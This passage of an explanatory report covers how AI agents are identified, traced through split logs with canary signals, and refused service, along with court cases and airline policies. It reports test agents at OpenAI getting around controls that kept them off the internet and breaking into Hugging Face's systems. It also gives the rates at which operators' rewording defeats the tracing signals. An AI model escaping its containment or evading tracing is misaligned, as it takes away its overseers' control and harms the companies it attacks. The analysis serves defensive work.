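| Her agent | She authorised her agent, and the fare agent placed the order | Whether the fare agent was working for her or had only obtained a copy of her delegation |
| The fare agent | She authorised her agent, which authorised the fare agent | Whether the fare agent placed this order or someone else attached copies of the delegations |

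The site can see each of these gaps, so it can refuse the order or ask the woman to confirm it. It gets no warning if an intermediary replaces the chain with a new one. The clerk at the travel agency could sign a new delegation in his own name and give it to his own agent. Every signature would be valid, and the chain would end at the clerk. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because the clerk did authorise the order. Even when the scheme proves that a person accepted responsibility for an action, that person may have been acting for someone else.

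A complete chain can also permit too much. If the woman's agent hires two fare agents and allows each to spend 200 euros, both orders pass the check and she pays for two flights. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this with a system that deducts each purchase from a shared limit before issuing a single-use credential. Permissions can change during a transaction, too. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. Reid and colleagues therefore want agents to check their permissions again at the moment of purchase.

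Delegation also has drawbacks for honest users. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID provider could track which services a person's agents visit, and that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading.

Payment companies have been the first to build systems for identifying agents and verifying their permissions. *Provable Authority* mentions a Google protocol that records the user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the transaction's contents, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase. Payments are a sensible place to start because banks have to settle disputes over who authorised what.

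### What a human relay changes

If identification is meant to tell people when they are dealing with AI, it fails completely when a person relays the AI's output, as with the freelancer's client.

If the purpose is to limit how much an agent can do, it helps when a relay has to handle every action. Someone who needs two minutes to submit an order can submit 240 in an eight-hour day. The three agents on a gaming computer in the earlier example could attempt 432 purchases a day, so their operator would need almost two full-time relays. But a relay who only lends an identity slows an agent down very little. The laptop hosts set up a machine once, and the worker abroad then used it every day without their help. Proxy services likewise lend out accounts and let software act through them.

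A relay does leave somebody who can be held legally responsible. In the schemes the Justice Department described in April, Kejia Wang got nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang more than seven and a half. Knoot got 18 months and had to give up the $15,100 he had earned. The Justice Department counted eight sentencings of laptop hosts in the five months to May 2026. In an earlier operation, its investigators searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

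The people who hired the relays have mostly stayed beyond the reach of American courts. Eight others whom prosecutors charged in the Wang case were still at large in April, although investigators knew their names. Punishing the relays also takes years. The Wang scheme ran from about 2021 until October 2024, and the sentences came 18 months later.

It is hard to tell how much the prosecutions deter new relays. The Arizona, Wang, Knoot and related cases account for roughly $23 million over several years, while US agencies have estimated that North Korean IT workers earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests that most relays were never caught. But that estimate comes from a May 2022 advisory, before any of these defendants were sentenced, so it can't show whether the number of willing hosts has fallen since.

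Liability also deters only people who know what they are doing, and the Justice Department notes that some of the third parties in these schemes were unwitting. A clerk who books a flight for what looks like an ordinary customer has no reason to refuse, but can still tell an investigator who sent the request.

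## Split logs and tracing a harmful agent to an account

To trace a thief whose agent booked a flight with a stolen card, an investigator has to match the booking site's record of the order with an account in the deployer's log. This can be impossible even when both companies keep accurate logs, because neither log contains the other company's reference number. The time of the order narrows the search, but a large deployer may be running many thousands of sessions in the same minute.

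*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) calls this the attribution gap. The victim sees the harmful actions but can't tell which account is behind them, and the deployer that can see the account doesn't see what the agent did. The gap is widest when an operator runs the agent's software on her own machine and only pays the deployer for access to the model. The deployer then receives the text her software sends and returns the model's answer, but can't see what the software does with it.

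Human attackers leave the same gap, and investigators can already close it in individual cases by combining platform records, payments and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept this, but they are concerned that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, while one operator can run many agents at once.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face

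On 8 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks began to get around the controls that kept them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not intend this and was not trying to hide, so it was not a noncompliant actor as defined here. The case is still useful because attribution took a week even though both companies had detailed records and neither had a reason to obstruct the other.

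Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the order of the attack and identify the credentials the agents had touched. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, nothing at that point connected the alert to Hugging Face. Investigators then examined an account on another company's service, where the agents had been storing files, and found Hugging Face credentials in it. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about replacing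 the credentials.

Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the host name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

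The credentials, the storage account and the host name appeared in both sets of evidence and therefore served as an identifier, although nobody had designed them for that. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had already recognised the host name as OpenAI's.

A criminal's agents would probably have been harder to trace. OpenAI began investigating because its agents had also attacked the company's own systems, which set off an alert. If a customer's agents had attacked only Hugging Face, they would not have set off that alert. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, which might have led it to the customer's account. OpenAI would still have needed some way to learn that Hugging Face was the victim.

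### The breach notified in Spain

In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, AEPD, announced its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026) reports that the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then found another weakness in the application and used it to change personal data and open invoices.

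Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* describes the agent as one that "went rogue", but AEPD's own account refers to a third party who allegedly used the agent as an instrument. If that is right, the agent had an operator, and the published information gives little idea of who it is.

AEPD has said that the agent used a well-known language model, but according to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, it named neither the model nor the organisation attacked. Knowing the model would not be enough to identify the account. If only one deployer offers the model, that deployer would still have to find the right session. If the model is open-weight, the session could be with any of several hosting companies, or with none. The site's log of the successful login may not help either, because it could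 lead to a customer whose password somebody had stolen.

The details come from the affected organisation's notification, which the AEPD is still reviewing. The agency received 919 breach notifications in July and warns against inferring a trend from one case (AEPD, 2026). More breaches could have involved agents, since an organisation can report an agent only if it realises one was involved.

### When the logs have expired

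Investigators can combine two companies' logs only until one company deletes its records. If a customer's agents had attacked Hugging Face through a service that kept logs for 72 hours, as Google once did under its no-logging terms, the last entries from the attack would have expired on 16 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion that day, and the two companies compared evidence four days later.

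Legal deadlines can also be too slow. EU law generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it discovers a breach to notify the regulator, so the regulator may not learn of a breach for three days even if the organisation discovers it immediately.

If a deployer keeps no text, it may still have billing records that show which customers used its models at the time of the attack. Those records could be useful if the deployer is a small hosting company with few customers. At a large deployer, they would include thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

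Data protection law pushes companies to keep less data. In February 2026, the AEPD published guidance asking organisations to limit their logs and set retention periods, according to *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Letslaw. The AEPD, which also received the Spanish notification, therefore discourages the long logs that could help trace such an attacker. This is reasonable, because most of what those logs contain concerns people who have harmed nobody. As a compromise, deployers could keep logs briefly by default but preserve the relevant hours as soon as they receive a credible report, while the parties settle who may read them. This would help only victims who notice the attack quickly.

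### Placing a signal for the deployer to find

Chocron and colleagues propose linking the two logs with a distinctive signal they call a canary. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary where the agent will read it. The agent's software has to send what it reads to the model, so the canary also appears in the deployer's log, next to an account.

Suppose an agent is running a romance scam on a messaging platform, and one victim reports it:

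1. The platform's abuse team takes over the victim's side of the conversation. It chooses its signals, keeps the choice secret and writes a reply that contains them.
2. The team notes when the agent received the reply. It sends the signals and a narrow time window around that moment to every participating deployer, since it doesn't know which one the agent uses.
3. Each deployer searches the sessions that were active in that window and counts how many of the signals each one contains.
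4. A deployer with matching sessions ranks them. It can investigate the accounts itself and warn or suspend their owners, or pass the results to the authority for legal process.

Tracing an agent this way requires nothing from the operator, and honest agents don't have to carry an identifier. The deployer searches the logs, so the authority doesn't see unrelated customers' conversations. But the deployer must keep logs that link each session to an account, search them honestly and not warn the operator.

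It is harder to get signals to an agent that chooses its own route than to one that waits for replies. The authority has to predict where the agent will go next, for example by noticing that it is working through a company's computers in order, and place signals there in advance. The authority also needs a trigger that records when the agent reads them. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never sees the signals, but this doesn't make an innocent account look guilty.

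The method reduces the problem of short retention, because the authority creates new evidence and can ask for it within hours. But the agent must still be active for the authority to create that evidence. Once the card thief's agent has bought its ticket and stopped, it won't read anything more. A message the victim sent earlier can sometimes serve as the signal instead, because any long enough passage works if it is unique within the time window, but only if the old log still exists.

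Tracing can also conflict with stopping the attack. Hugging Face shut the intruders out and rebuilt the machines they had taken over. To use this method, it would have had to show the agents signals before shutting them out, or leave them something harmless to read.

### Exact text and meaning

The simplest signal is an exact piece of text, which Chocron and colleagues call a lexical canary. Their example is a reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a message to customer support. Hardly any other session will contain that code, so the deployer can run an ordinary text search and expect almost no false matches.

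Exact text is easily altered, though. A voice agent's speech recognition may transcribe the code incorrectly, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before the model sees it. These are normal ways to process content and don't imply that the operator is hiding. An operator who is hiding can reword incoming text, which removes the code even if no one has noticed it.

A semantic canary is a property of the content's meaning or style, such as a caller's anger or the fact that a web page is a trade supplier's catalogue. It can survive rewording, because an angry message is usually still angry in different words. The agent often needs the information too, since a scammer who can't tell that the victim is angry will reply badly. The deployer trains a classifier in advance to detect these properties.

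Many sessions contain an angry message, so a single property isn't enough to identify anyone. The authority therefore draws k properties at random from a longer list, and a session counts as a match if the classifier finds at least m of them. A list of 30 properties has 142,506 possible combinations of five. An operator may know the whole list, but only the authority and the deployers it asks know which combination the authority chose.

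The choice of m is a compromise. Suppose each property occurs in 10% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others, and the authority chooses five. The chance that an unrelated session matches is then:

| Properties required (m) | Unrelated sessions that match |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% |

A higher m gives fewer false matches but makes the deployer more likely to miss the right session, because the classifier makes mistakes and the agent's software may drop part of the content. False matches can also be much more common than this calculation suggests, because real properties aren't independent. For example, a page that looks like a shop's catalogue is more likely to have many menus.

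### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and simulated cyberattacks. They had a language model generate 200,000 twelve-message conversations on everyday topics, and they inserted signals into pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the cyberattacks, they built 15 small websites with deliberate security flaws, and an agent tried to break into each one and find a hidden piece of text.

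When no one tried to remove exact codes, the deployer's search recovered every one that the researchers put in a conversation or in a website's responses to the attacking agent. When a language model extracted the content of web pages first, the best-placed codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

For meaning-based signals, the researchers report recovery, the share of marked sessions that the search finds, and the false-match rate, the share of unmarked sessions that it wrongly returns. These are their selected results with five signals:

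| Setting | Matches required | Recovery | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Simulated cyberattacks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A search that wrongly returns a tenth of all web sessions is of little use. Requiring all five signals reduced the false-match rate for web pages to 2.0%, but recovery fell to 86.3%.

The figures for cyberattacks are the least certain. The researchers measured false matches on only 150 unmarked sessions, so one more match would raise the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. They also chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing results for different settings, which tends to make performance look better than it is. In both the web and cyber tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier may have found more signals in them partly because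 they contained more text.

The conversation test has plenty of data, but all of it is synthetic. A classifier trained on conversations generated by one model might do worse with real victims, who make spelling mistakes, change the subject and write in many languages.

### Operators who expect to be traced

The researchers also tested operators who know about the method and process incoming content to defeat it. In the first test, the operator has everything reworded without knowing which properties the authority might use. In the second, the operator knows the full list and targets the properties on it, but doesn't know which five the authority chose. Recovery with five signals was:

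| Setting | No evasion | General rewording | Targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Simulated cyberattacks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Web pages held up because they repeat their purpose in menus, headings and text, so some of the evidence usually survives. A short message may express a property only once, so conversations are the weak point, which is a problem because scams and harassment take place there.

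Chocron and colleagues argue, with some evidence, that evasion damages the agent's own work. When they used nine signals in each conversation, targeted rewriting doubled message length and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, but recovery was still 84.7%. In the cyber tests, the rewriting reduced the share of websites the agent broke into from 39% to 17% with six signals, and from 31% to 9% with seven.

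These losses were measured in different settings from the recovery figures in the table, so they don't show what an operator would have to give up to reduce recovery in conversations to 19.2%. The cyber results are also noisy. With five signals, in a sample of 28 sessions, the agent did slightly better with targeted rewriting than without it. For conversations, the researchers measured how much content was lost but not whether a scam would still have worked. A scammer who already sends clumsy messages to hundreds of people might accept the lost content.

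An operator could also prevent a match by having the agent abandon any session that might contain enough signals, but ordinary content contains the same properties. At the settings the researchers chose for this test, the agent would have abandoned 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 42.7% of unmarked cyber sessions. That would be a heavy loss for most businesses, including criminal ones, though someone who needs only one success might still accept it.

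### How many innocent accounts match

Even a low false-match rate produces many false candidates when a deployer has many customers. In the conversation tests with nine signals, requiring six matches gave 79.0% recovery and a false-match rate of 0.20%. If 100,000 sessions are active in the time window, the search returns about

100,000 × 0.002 = 200

false candidates. It also returns the right session 79% of the time, so any one candidate has only about a 0.4% chance of being the right one. With five signals and the 1.5% false-match rate, there would be about 1,500 false candidates.

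The authority can repeat the trial with a new set of signals and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the trials are independent, the number of false candidates after t trials is 100,000 × 0.002^t, and the chance that the right session is still among the candidates is 0.79^t:

| Trials | False candidates expected | Right session still included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 62% |
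| 3 | 0.0008 | 49% |

A second trial removes almost all the false candidates but moderately reduces the authority's chance of finding the right session. A third is hardly worthwhile, because few false candidates remain and the authority would lose the right session about half the time.

Independence here means that a session that matched by chance the first time is no more likely than any other to match the second time. That assumption is probably too optimistic. A long, emotional conversation that touches on many subjects has many of the listed properties, so it is more likely to match any selection of them. If sessions that matched once had a 5% chance of matching again, a second trial would leave 10 false candidates instead of 0.4. Chocron and colleagues decline to assume that properties occur independently within a session, and their published rates don't include how often the same session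 matches twice.

Recovery may not be independent across the two trials either, but this could help the authority. If the agent's software handles both messages the same way, a session found once is more likely to be found again, and recovery after two trials could be between 62% and 79%.

The deployer can narrow the list further by comparing each candidate's outputs with the messages the victim received, which should eliminate most innocent sessions quickly. But this means a person or program reads the conversations of up to 200 uninvolved customers. Automatically suspending every matching account would be much worse. Chocron and colleagues want a review before anyone acts on a match, and want deployers to accept only authorised requests and record them. These safeguards matter because the same search could identify a journalist running a research agent as easily as a scammer.

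### From the account to the operator

The method finds an account, which may not belong to the operator. The search leads to the key's owner if the operator used a stolen API key, or to a reseller if the operator bought access through one. The reseller would then have to search its own records. An operator can also divide the work between deployers. Chocron and colleagues mention an operator who used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI to break into several Mexican government bodies. In such a case, each deployer's log would contain only part of the attack, and a signal would appear only in the log of the deployer whose model had read it.

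Companies that host open-weight models can take part in the same way as the developers of closed models. An operator who wanted to avoid tracing would presumably choose a host that doesn't participate or keeps no logs. The method can't trace self-hosted agents, because no deployer has a log to search.

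## Refusing service to unidentified agents

Even a self-hosted agent needs other companies for most of what it does. Service providers can therefore turn away any agent without an identifier they accept. A bank could refuse to make a transfer, a shop to fill an order, a cloud company to rent out a machine, and a laboratory supplier to ship a parcel. The operator can still choose not to identify her agent, but she loses access to services that require identification.

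Refusing service to unidentified agents can prevent harm, whereas tracing begins after it, and the provider doesn't need to find out who the operator is. But the provider must notice that a visitor is an agent, because the site won't ask for an identifier if the agent passes for a human customer. Identified agents also need to receive some benefit, or their operators will hide them.

A provider can avoid having to detect agents by asking every customer for a credential, whether or not an agent is acting, as banks already do.

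### Payment schemes and customer checks

Mastercard's scheme for purchases by agents, Agent Pay, replaces the customer's card number with a token that works only for one registered agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has approved agents sign their requests to merchants, much as in Web Bot Auth, and the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or about to pay. With an agent-specific token, the flight to Lisbon would go roughly like this:

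1. The deployer registers its agent with the card network, which checks the company.
2. The woman in Oslo adds her card, and her bank confirms that she is the cardholder. The network issues a token tied to that agent and to the limits she sets.
3. The agent presents the token at checkout. The network checks that the token belongs to this agent, and the bank approves or refuses the payment.

A card thief would have trouble at the second step if the bank's check is good, but he can avoid the scheme by having his agent type the stolen card number into the ordinary payment form, as a person would. As long as merchants accept plain card numbers, the schemes mostly identify agents whose makers want to be identified.

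Card networks could encourage registration without detecting unregistered agents by relieving merchants of fraud losses only when an agent pays with a registered token. Merchants would then have a reason to prefer registered agents and perhaps to ask everyone else for extra confirmation.

A bank's identity check on a customer also covers the payments her agent makes, so a payment is often the first thing that links an unidentified agent's activity to a name. That name may be wrong, because criminals open accounts with stolen identities or pay other people to receive money for them. Some cryptocurrency wallets have no verified owner.

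### Proving that a person exists

Some services don't need to know a customer's name. A ticket shop, for example, may only want to stop one operator from posing as 500 customers. A personhood credential is meant for such cases. It proves that its holder is a real person who has not already obtained another credential from the same issuer, without revealing who the person is.

The issuer might be a government office, or a company such as World, which scans people's irises. It checks that the applicant is a person who hasn't enrolled before, then issues a credential that she keeps on her phone. When a site asks for proof, the phone shows cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also computes a pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the name of the site. She has the same pseudonym whenever she returns to that site and a different one on every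 other site, so the site can limit or ban her but can't match its records of her with those of other sites.

A limit on requests per person then holds no matter how many agents an operator runs. To regain the advantage of 500 Sybil identities, he needs credentials from 500 people. Some people would sell or rent theirs, but the operator would have to find 500 of them and, at $10 each, pay $5,000.

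A personhood credential doesn't prove that a person is at the keyboard, since its holder can let an agent use it. That is acceptable if the aim is to limit how much each person can do. But a site weakens that limit if it accepts several issuers, because one person can get a credential from each. Because the scheme protects privacy, the pseudonym also gives police little help in finding a thief. Personhood credentials are therefore better suited to preventing overload and fake reviews than to identifying who is responsible for an act.

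### How many providers have to enforce

An operator turned away by one provider can try another. Suppose n providers sell an interchangeable service, and each one turns away unidentified agents with probability c, independently of the others. All of them refuse with probability c^n, so the chance that at least one doesn't is

1 − c^n.

| Chance that each provider enforces (c) | 1 provider | 3 providers | 10 providers | 100 providers |
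|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

With ten providers, each has to refuse unidentified agents about 99% of the time to keep an operator's chance of getting service as low as with a single provider that refuses them 90% of the time. With a hundred providers, even a 99% refusal rate leaves the operator a better than even chance of getting service from at least one.

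Independence is a strong assumption, because many websites buy their bot detection from the same few companies. If ten providers always succeed or fail together, the gap stays at 10%, as if there were only one. But one provider may specialise in customers whom the others refuse. If nine providers always enforce and the tenth never does, the average is still 90%, and the agent always gets in. This second case is probably the more realistic problem for serious crime, because a criminal will look for that tenth provider.

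If a tenth of a large number of providers are lax and an operator searching for one can't tell which they are, he will be refused nine times on average before a provider serves him. Providers that share records of these refusals could use them as a warning.

Defenders have better odds when a crime requires several kinds of service. If an operator needs two, each sold by ten independent providers that enforce 90% of the time, the chance of a gap is about 65% for each service and 42% (0.65 × 0.65) for both. If only one company sells the second service, the chance of a gap in both falls to 6.5% (0.65 × 0.10). Strict checks at one scarce supplier can therefore achieve more than moderate checks at many ordinary ones.

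The services most worth guarding are those with few providers, no easy substitute and a potential for serious harm. Card networks, which can be used for fraud, are one example, since thousands of banks and millions of shops depend on a handful of them. Suppliers of custom-made DNA, which could be used to make biological weapons, are another. These suppliers can check every customer and order, so they don't need to recognise an agent. The largest cloud deployments may also qualify. Flight searches, news articles and most retail goods don't, because an agent refused at one site can usually get the same thing elsewhere.

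Access to an existing account is a special case because only the company that runs the account can grant it. Amazon's checks on agents can protect its customers even if unidentified agents buy just as many batteries from other sellers.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop from inside a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law.

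While the case was under way, Amazon added an identification requirement to its contracts. It told merchants who sell through its store that all AI agents must identify themselves as automated, follow a new Agent Policy and stop when Amazon asks. The deadline was 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*.

Those terms bind sellers, while shoppers have separate Conditions of Use. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* reproduces agent terms from a version dated 5 May 2026. An agent must put "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string of every request. It must not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, must not solve CAPTCHAs, and must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. Amazon can still tell an agent that meets all these requirements to stay away, and the agent must comply.

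On 9 March 2026 a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. A precedent was the 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even where users had shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied that framework to AI agents.

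The injunction had little time to work, because two appeal judges had suspended it by 17 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in June and overturned the injunction on 4 August. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

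Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its amended complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the judge dismissed some of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. No court has finally decided whether Perplexity may send the Assistant to Amazon.

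### Who accesses the site

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon would probably fail on the first element, because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers.

The judges based this conclusion on how Comet works. When a customer asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page, which her browser carries out. Only the browser on her computer communicates with Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the clearest account of this came from outside the case, in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic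 Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined.

The court read "access" as entering a computer system. The statute punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation, and the court took that word to mean a person. It regarded the Assistant as a tool, so the customer using the Assistant was the person who entered Amazon's system. Power Ventures was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

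Amazon had argued that the Assistant does much more than a traditional browser, and Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper. The court held only that receiving screenshots and returning instructions is not, by itself, entry into Amazon's servers, and it didn't decide which comparison was better.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court worried ordinary users could be prosecuted for using an agent.

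The ruling is narrow. It leaves open whether a company would be responsible under the CFAA if its own servers contacted the website or if it had more control over the agent. This may matter for the iPhone and iPad claims if the Assistant works differently on those devices. The court also left contract and tort claims open, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

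Anti-hacking law is weakest against the agents that are hardest to detect, those running in a customer's own browser. A company runs a greater risk under the CFAA if its own servers contact the website. Ropes & Gray advise AI companies that an agent is less likely to raise CFAA concerns if the user's device remains the point of contact, which gives those companies another reason to build agents that websites struggle to detect.

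Contract law can still work against a company with a known address. In an earlier dispute, the Ninth Circuit held that the company hiQ did not violate the CFAA by collecting public data from LinkedIn. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

Contracts also apply to customers, who have usually agreed to the site's terms without reading them. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal position users would be in if Perplexity is not responsible. If websites rely more on contracts to keep agents out, people may break rules they didn't know existed. A thief using a stolen account hasn't agreed to the terms, and a threat to close the account hurts only its owner.

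The ruling does not require Amazon to serve agents. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. If Muse does not identify itself, as Amazon says, the block shows that a large retailer can recognise at least one undeclared commercial agent well enough to refuse it service.

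### United and Delta

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines barred outside AI agents from booking its flights. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, agents now need United's written permission to use its website or app. The airline's contract with passengers also forbids agents from making or changing bookings, even if the traveller supervises them or the booking goes through a travel agency. United says it will cancel such bookings without notice unless they were made before the ban. Search engines, ordinary browsers and accessibility tools are still allowed.

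United gave security and regulation as its reasons for the ban. It warned that customers who share their logins risk unwanted purchases or losing their frequent-flyer miles, and said that passengers must personally acknowledge at check-in that their bags contain no prohibited items. But its chief executive, Scott Kirby, also said he didn't want to create "another middleman". In *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United probably also wanted to avoid the cost of answering a surge of automated fare searches.

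Delta has chosen to watch agents before deciding what to restrict. Shaikh reports in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* that Bastian, Delta's chief executive, said the airline can identify agents when they arrive and will respond to those looking for fares. He added that because Delta knows who the customer is but not who her agent is, it will allow only actions it knows she wants. He gave checking in as an example but did not make clear whether the agent could complete it alone.

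Delta's policy gives agents less reason to hide than United's. An agent that identifies itself to Delta can at least get a fare, while one that identifies itself to United without permission gets nothing. United could change this by publishing its conditions for granting permission, but as of the announcement it had no agreements authorising outside personal agents.

Other companies are also divided. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Walmart has partnered with Muse, and Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. Southwest lets people search for its flights in ChatGPT and pay on its own website, so a person still makes the purchase.

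So far, few purchases are at stake. United has detected relatively few bookings by agents, and Delta calls its agent volumes modest. In the week of Halloween, agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides out of Uber's 320 million trips and deliveries, or about one in 635,000. Uber can count only the agents it recognises, so the true share may be higher.

When agents are this rare, refusing them can mean refusing mostly people. Suppose a detector catches every agent and wrongly flags only one person in 10,000. At Uber's reported share of agents, it would flag about 63 people for every agent. A news site might make a wrongly flagged person solve a puzzle, but United could cancel her seat. A company that refuses service based on a detector should therefore let customers prove that they made the booking themselves.

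### Duties to disclose

Several laws require AI systems to be identified as AI, but mostly to people. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name must design it so that people who interact with it directly are told that it is AI, unless this is obvious. The duty also covers systems released under open-source licences. Other parts of the article require labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on generated content. National authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

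If the woman's agent telephones a hotel in Lisbon, its maker has to ensure the receptionist knows she is talking to AI. If the agent fills in the hotel's booking form instead, the duty doesn't apply, because the agent isn't interacting with a human. The duty also concerns how companies design their products, and it offers little help against an operator who removes the notice from her own model.

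California's bot law took effect in July 2019 and applies to whoever uses the bot. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with people in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication and so influence a purchase or a vote. Users who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account that acts entirely or almost entirely without a person.

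Most shopping agents would fall outside this definition, because they use an account that their owner also uses. An agent that pays the advertised price is not deceiving the shop about the content of its order either. A scammer who runs fully automated accounts fits the definition much better, but is also the least likely to comply. The law places no duty on the platforms where bots operate.

Enforcement has been light. Publicised cases under the California law are hard to find after more than seven years. The law gives victims no right to sue, so it depends largely on public prosecutors using the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU duty is only a few months old, so a lack of fines would show little about how strictly authorities will apply it.

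Neither law requires an agent to identify itself to a website's software, or requires a website to refuse agents that don't. Amazon's terms go further, but they are a private contract. Ropes & Gray report growing interest in new federal and state legislation on agents. A law that required agents to identify themselves to service providers would help most against companies such as Perplexity, which a court can locate and fine.

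### Objections to refusing service

If every shop demanded the same identifier, its issuer could compile a record of where people's agents went and what they bought. Supporters can reply that personhood credentials use a different pseudonym at each site, and that a buyer who pays by card has already given up her anonymity to the bank. The second reply applies only to purchases. Someone who sends an agent to read about an illness or compare divorce lawyers doesn't normally have to identify herself, and a website could prevent little harm by asking her to. Requiring identification only for payments and dangerous goods would address much of this objection.

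A small developer may not be able to afford registration with every card network, bank and large retailer. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no company to register her agent, and she may be using it because of a disability. United exempts accessibility tools, but an agent that reads pages and presses buttons for a blind traveller does much the same work as one that books flights for someone who wants to save time. A single registration that many providers accept would reduce the cost. Providers could also give unregistered agents lower limits instead of refusing them, unless a single successful abuse of the service could do great harm.

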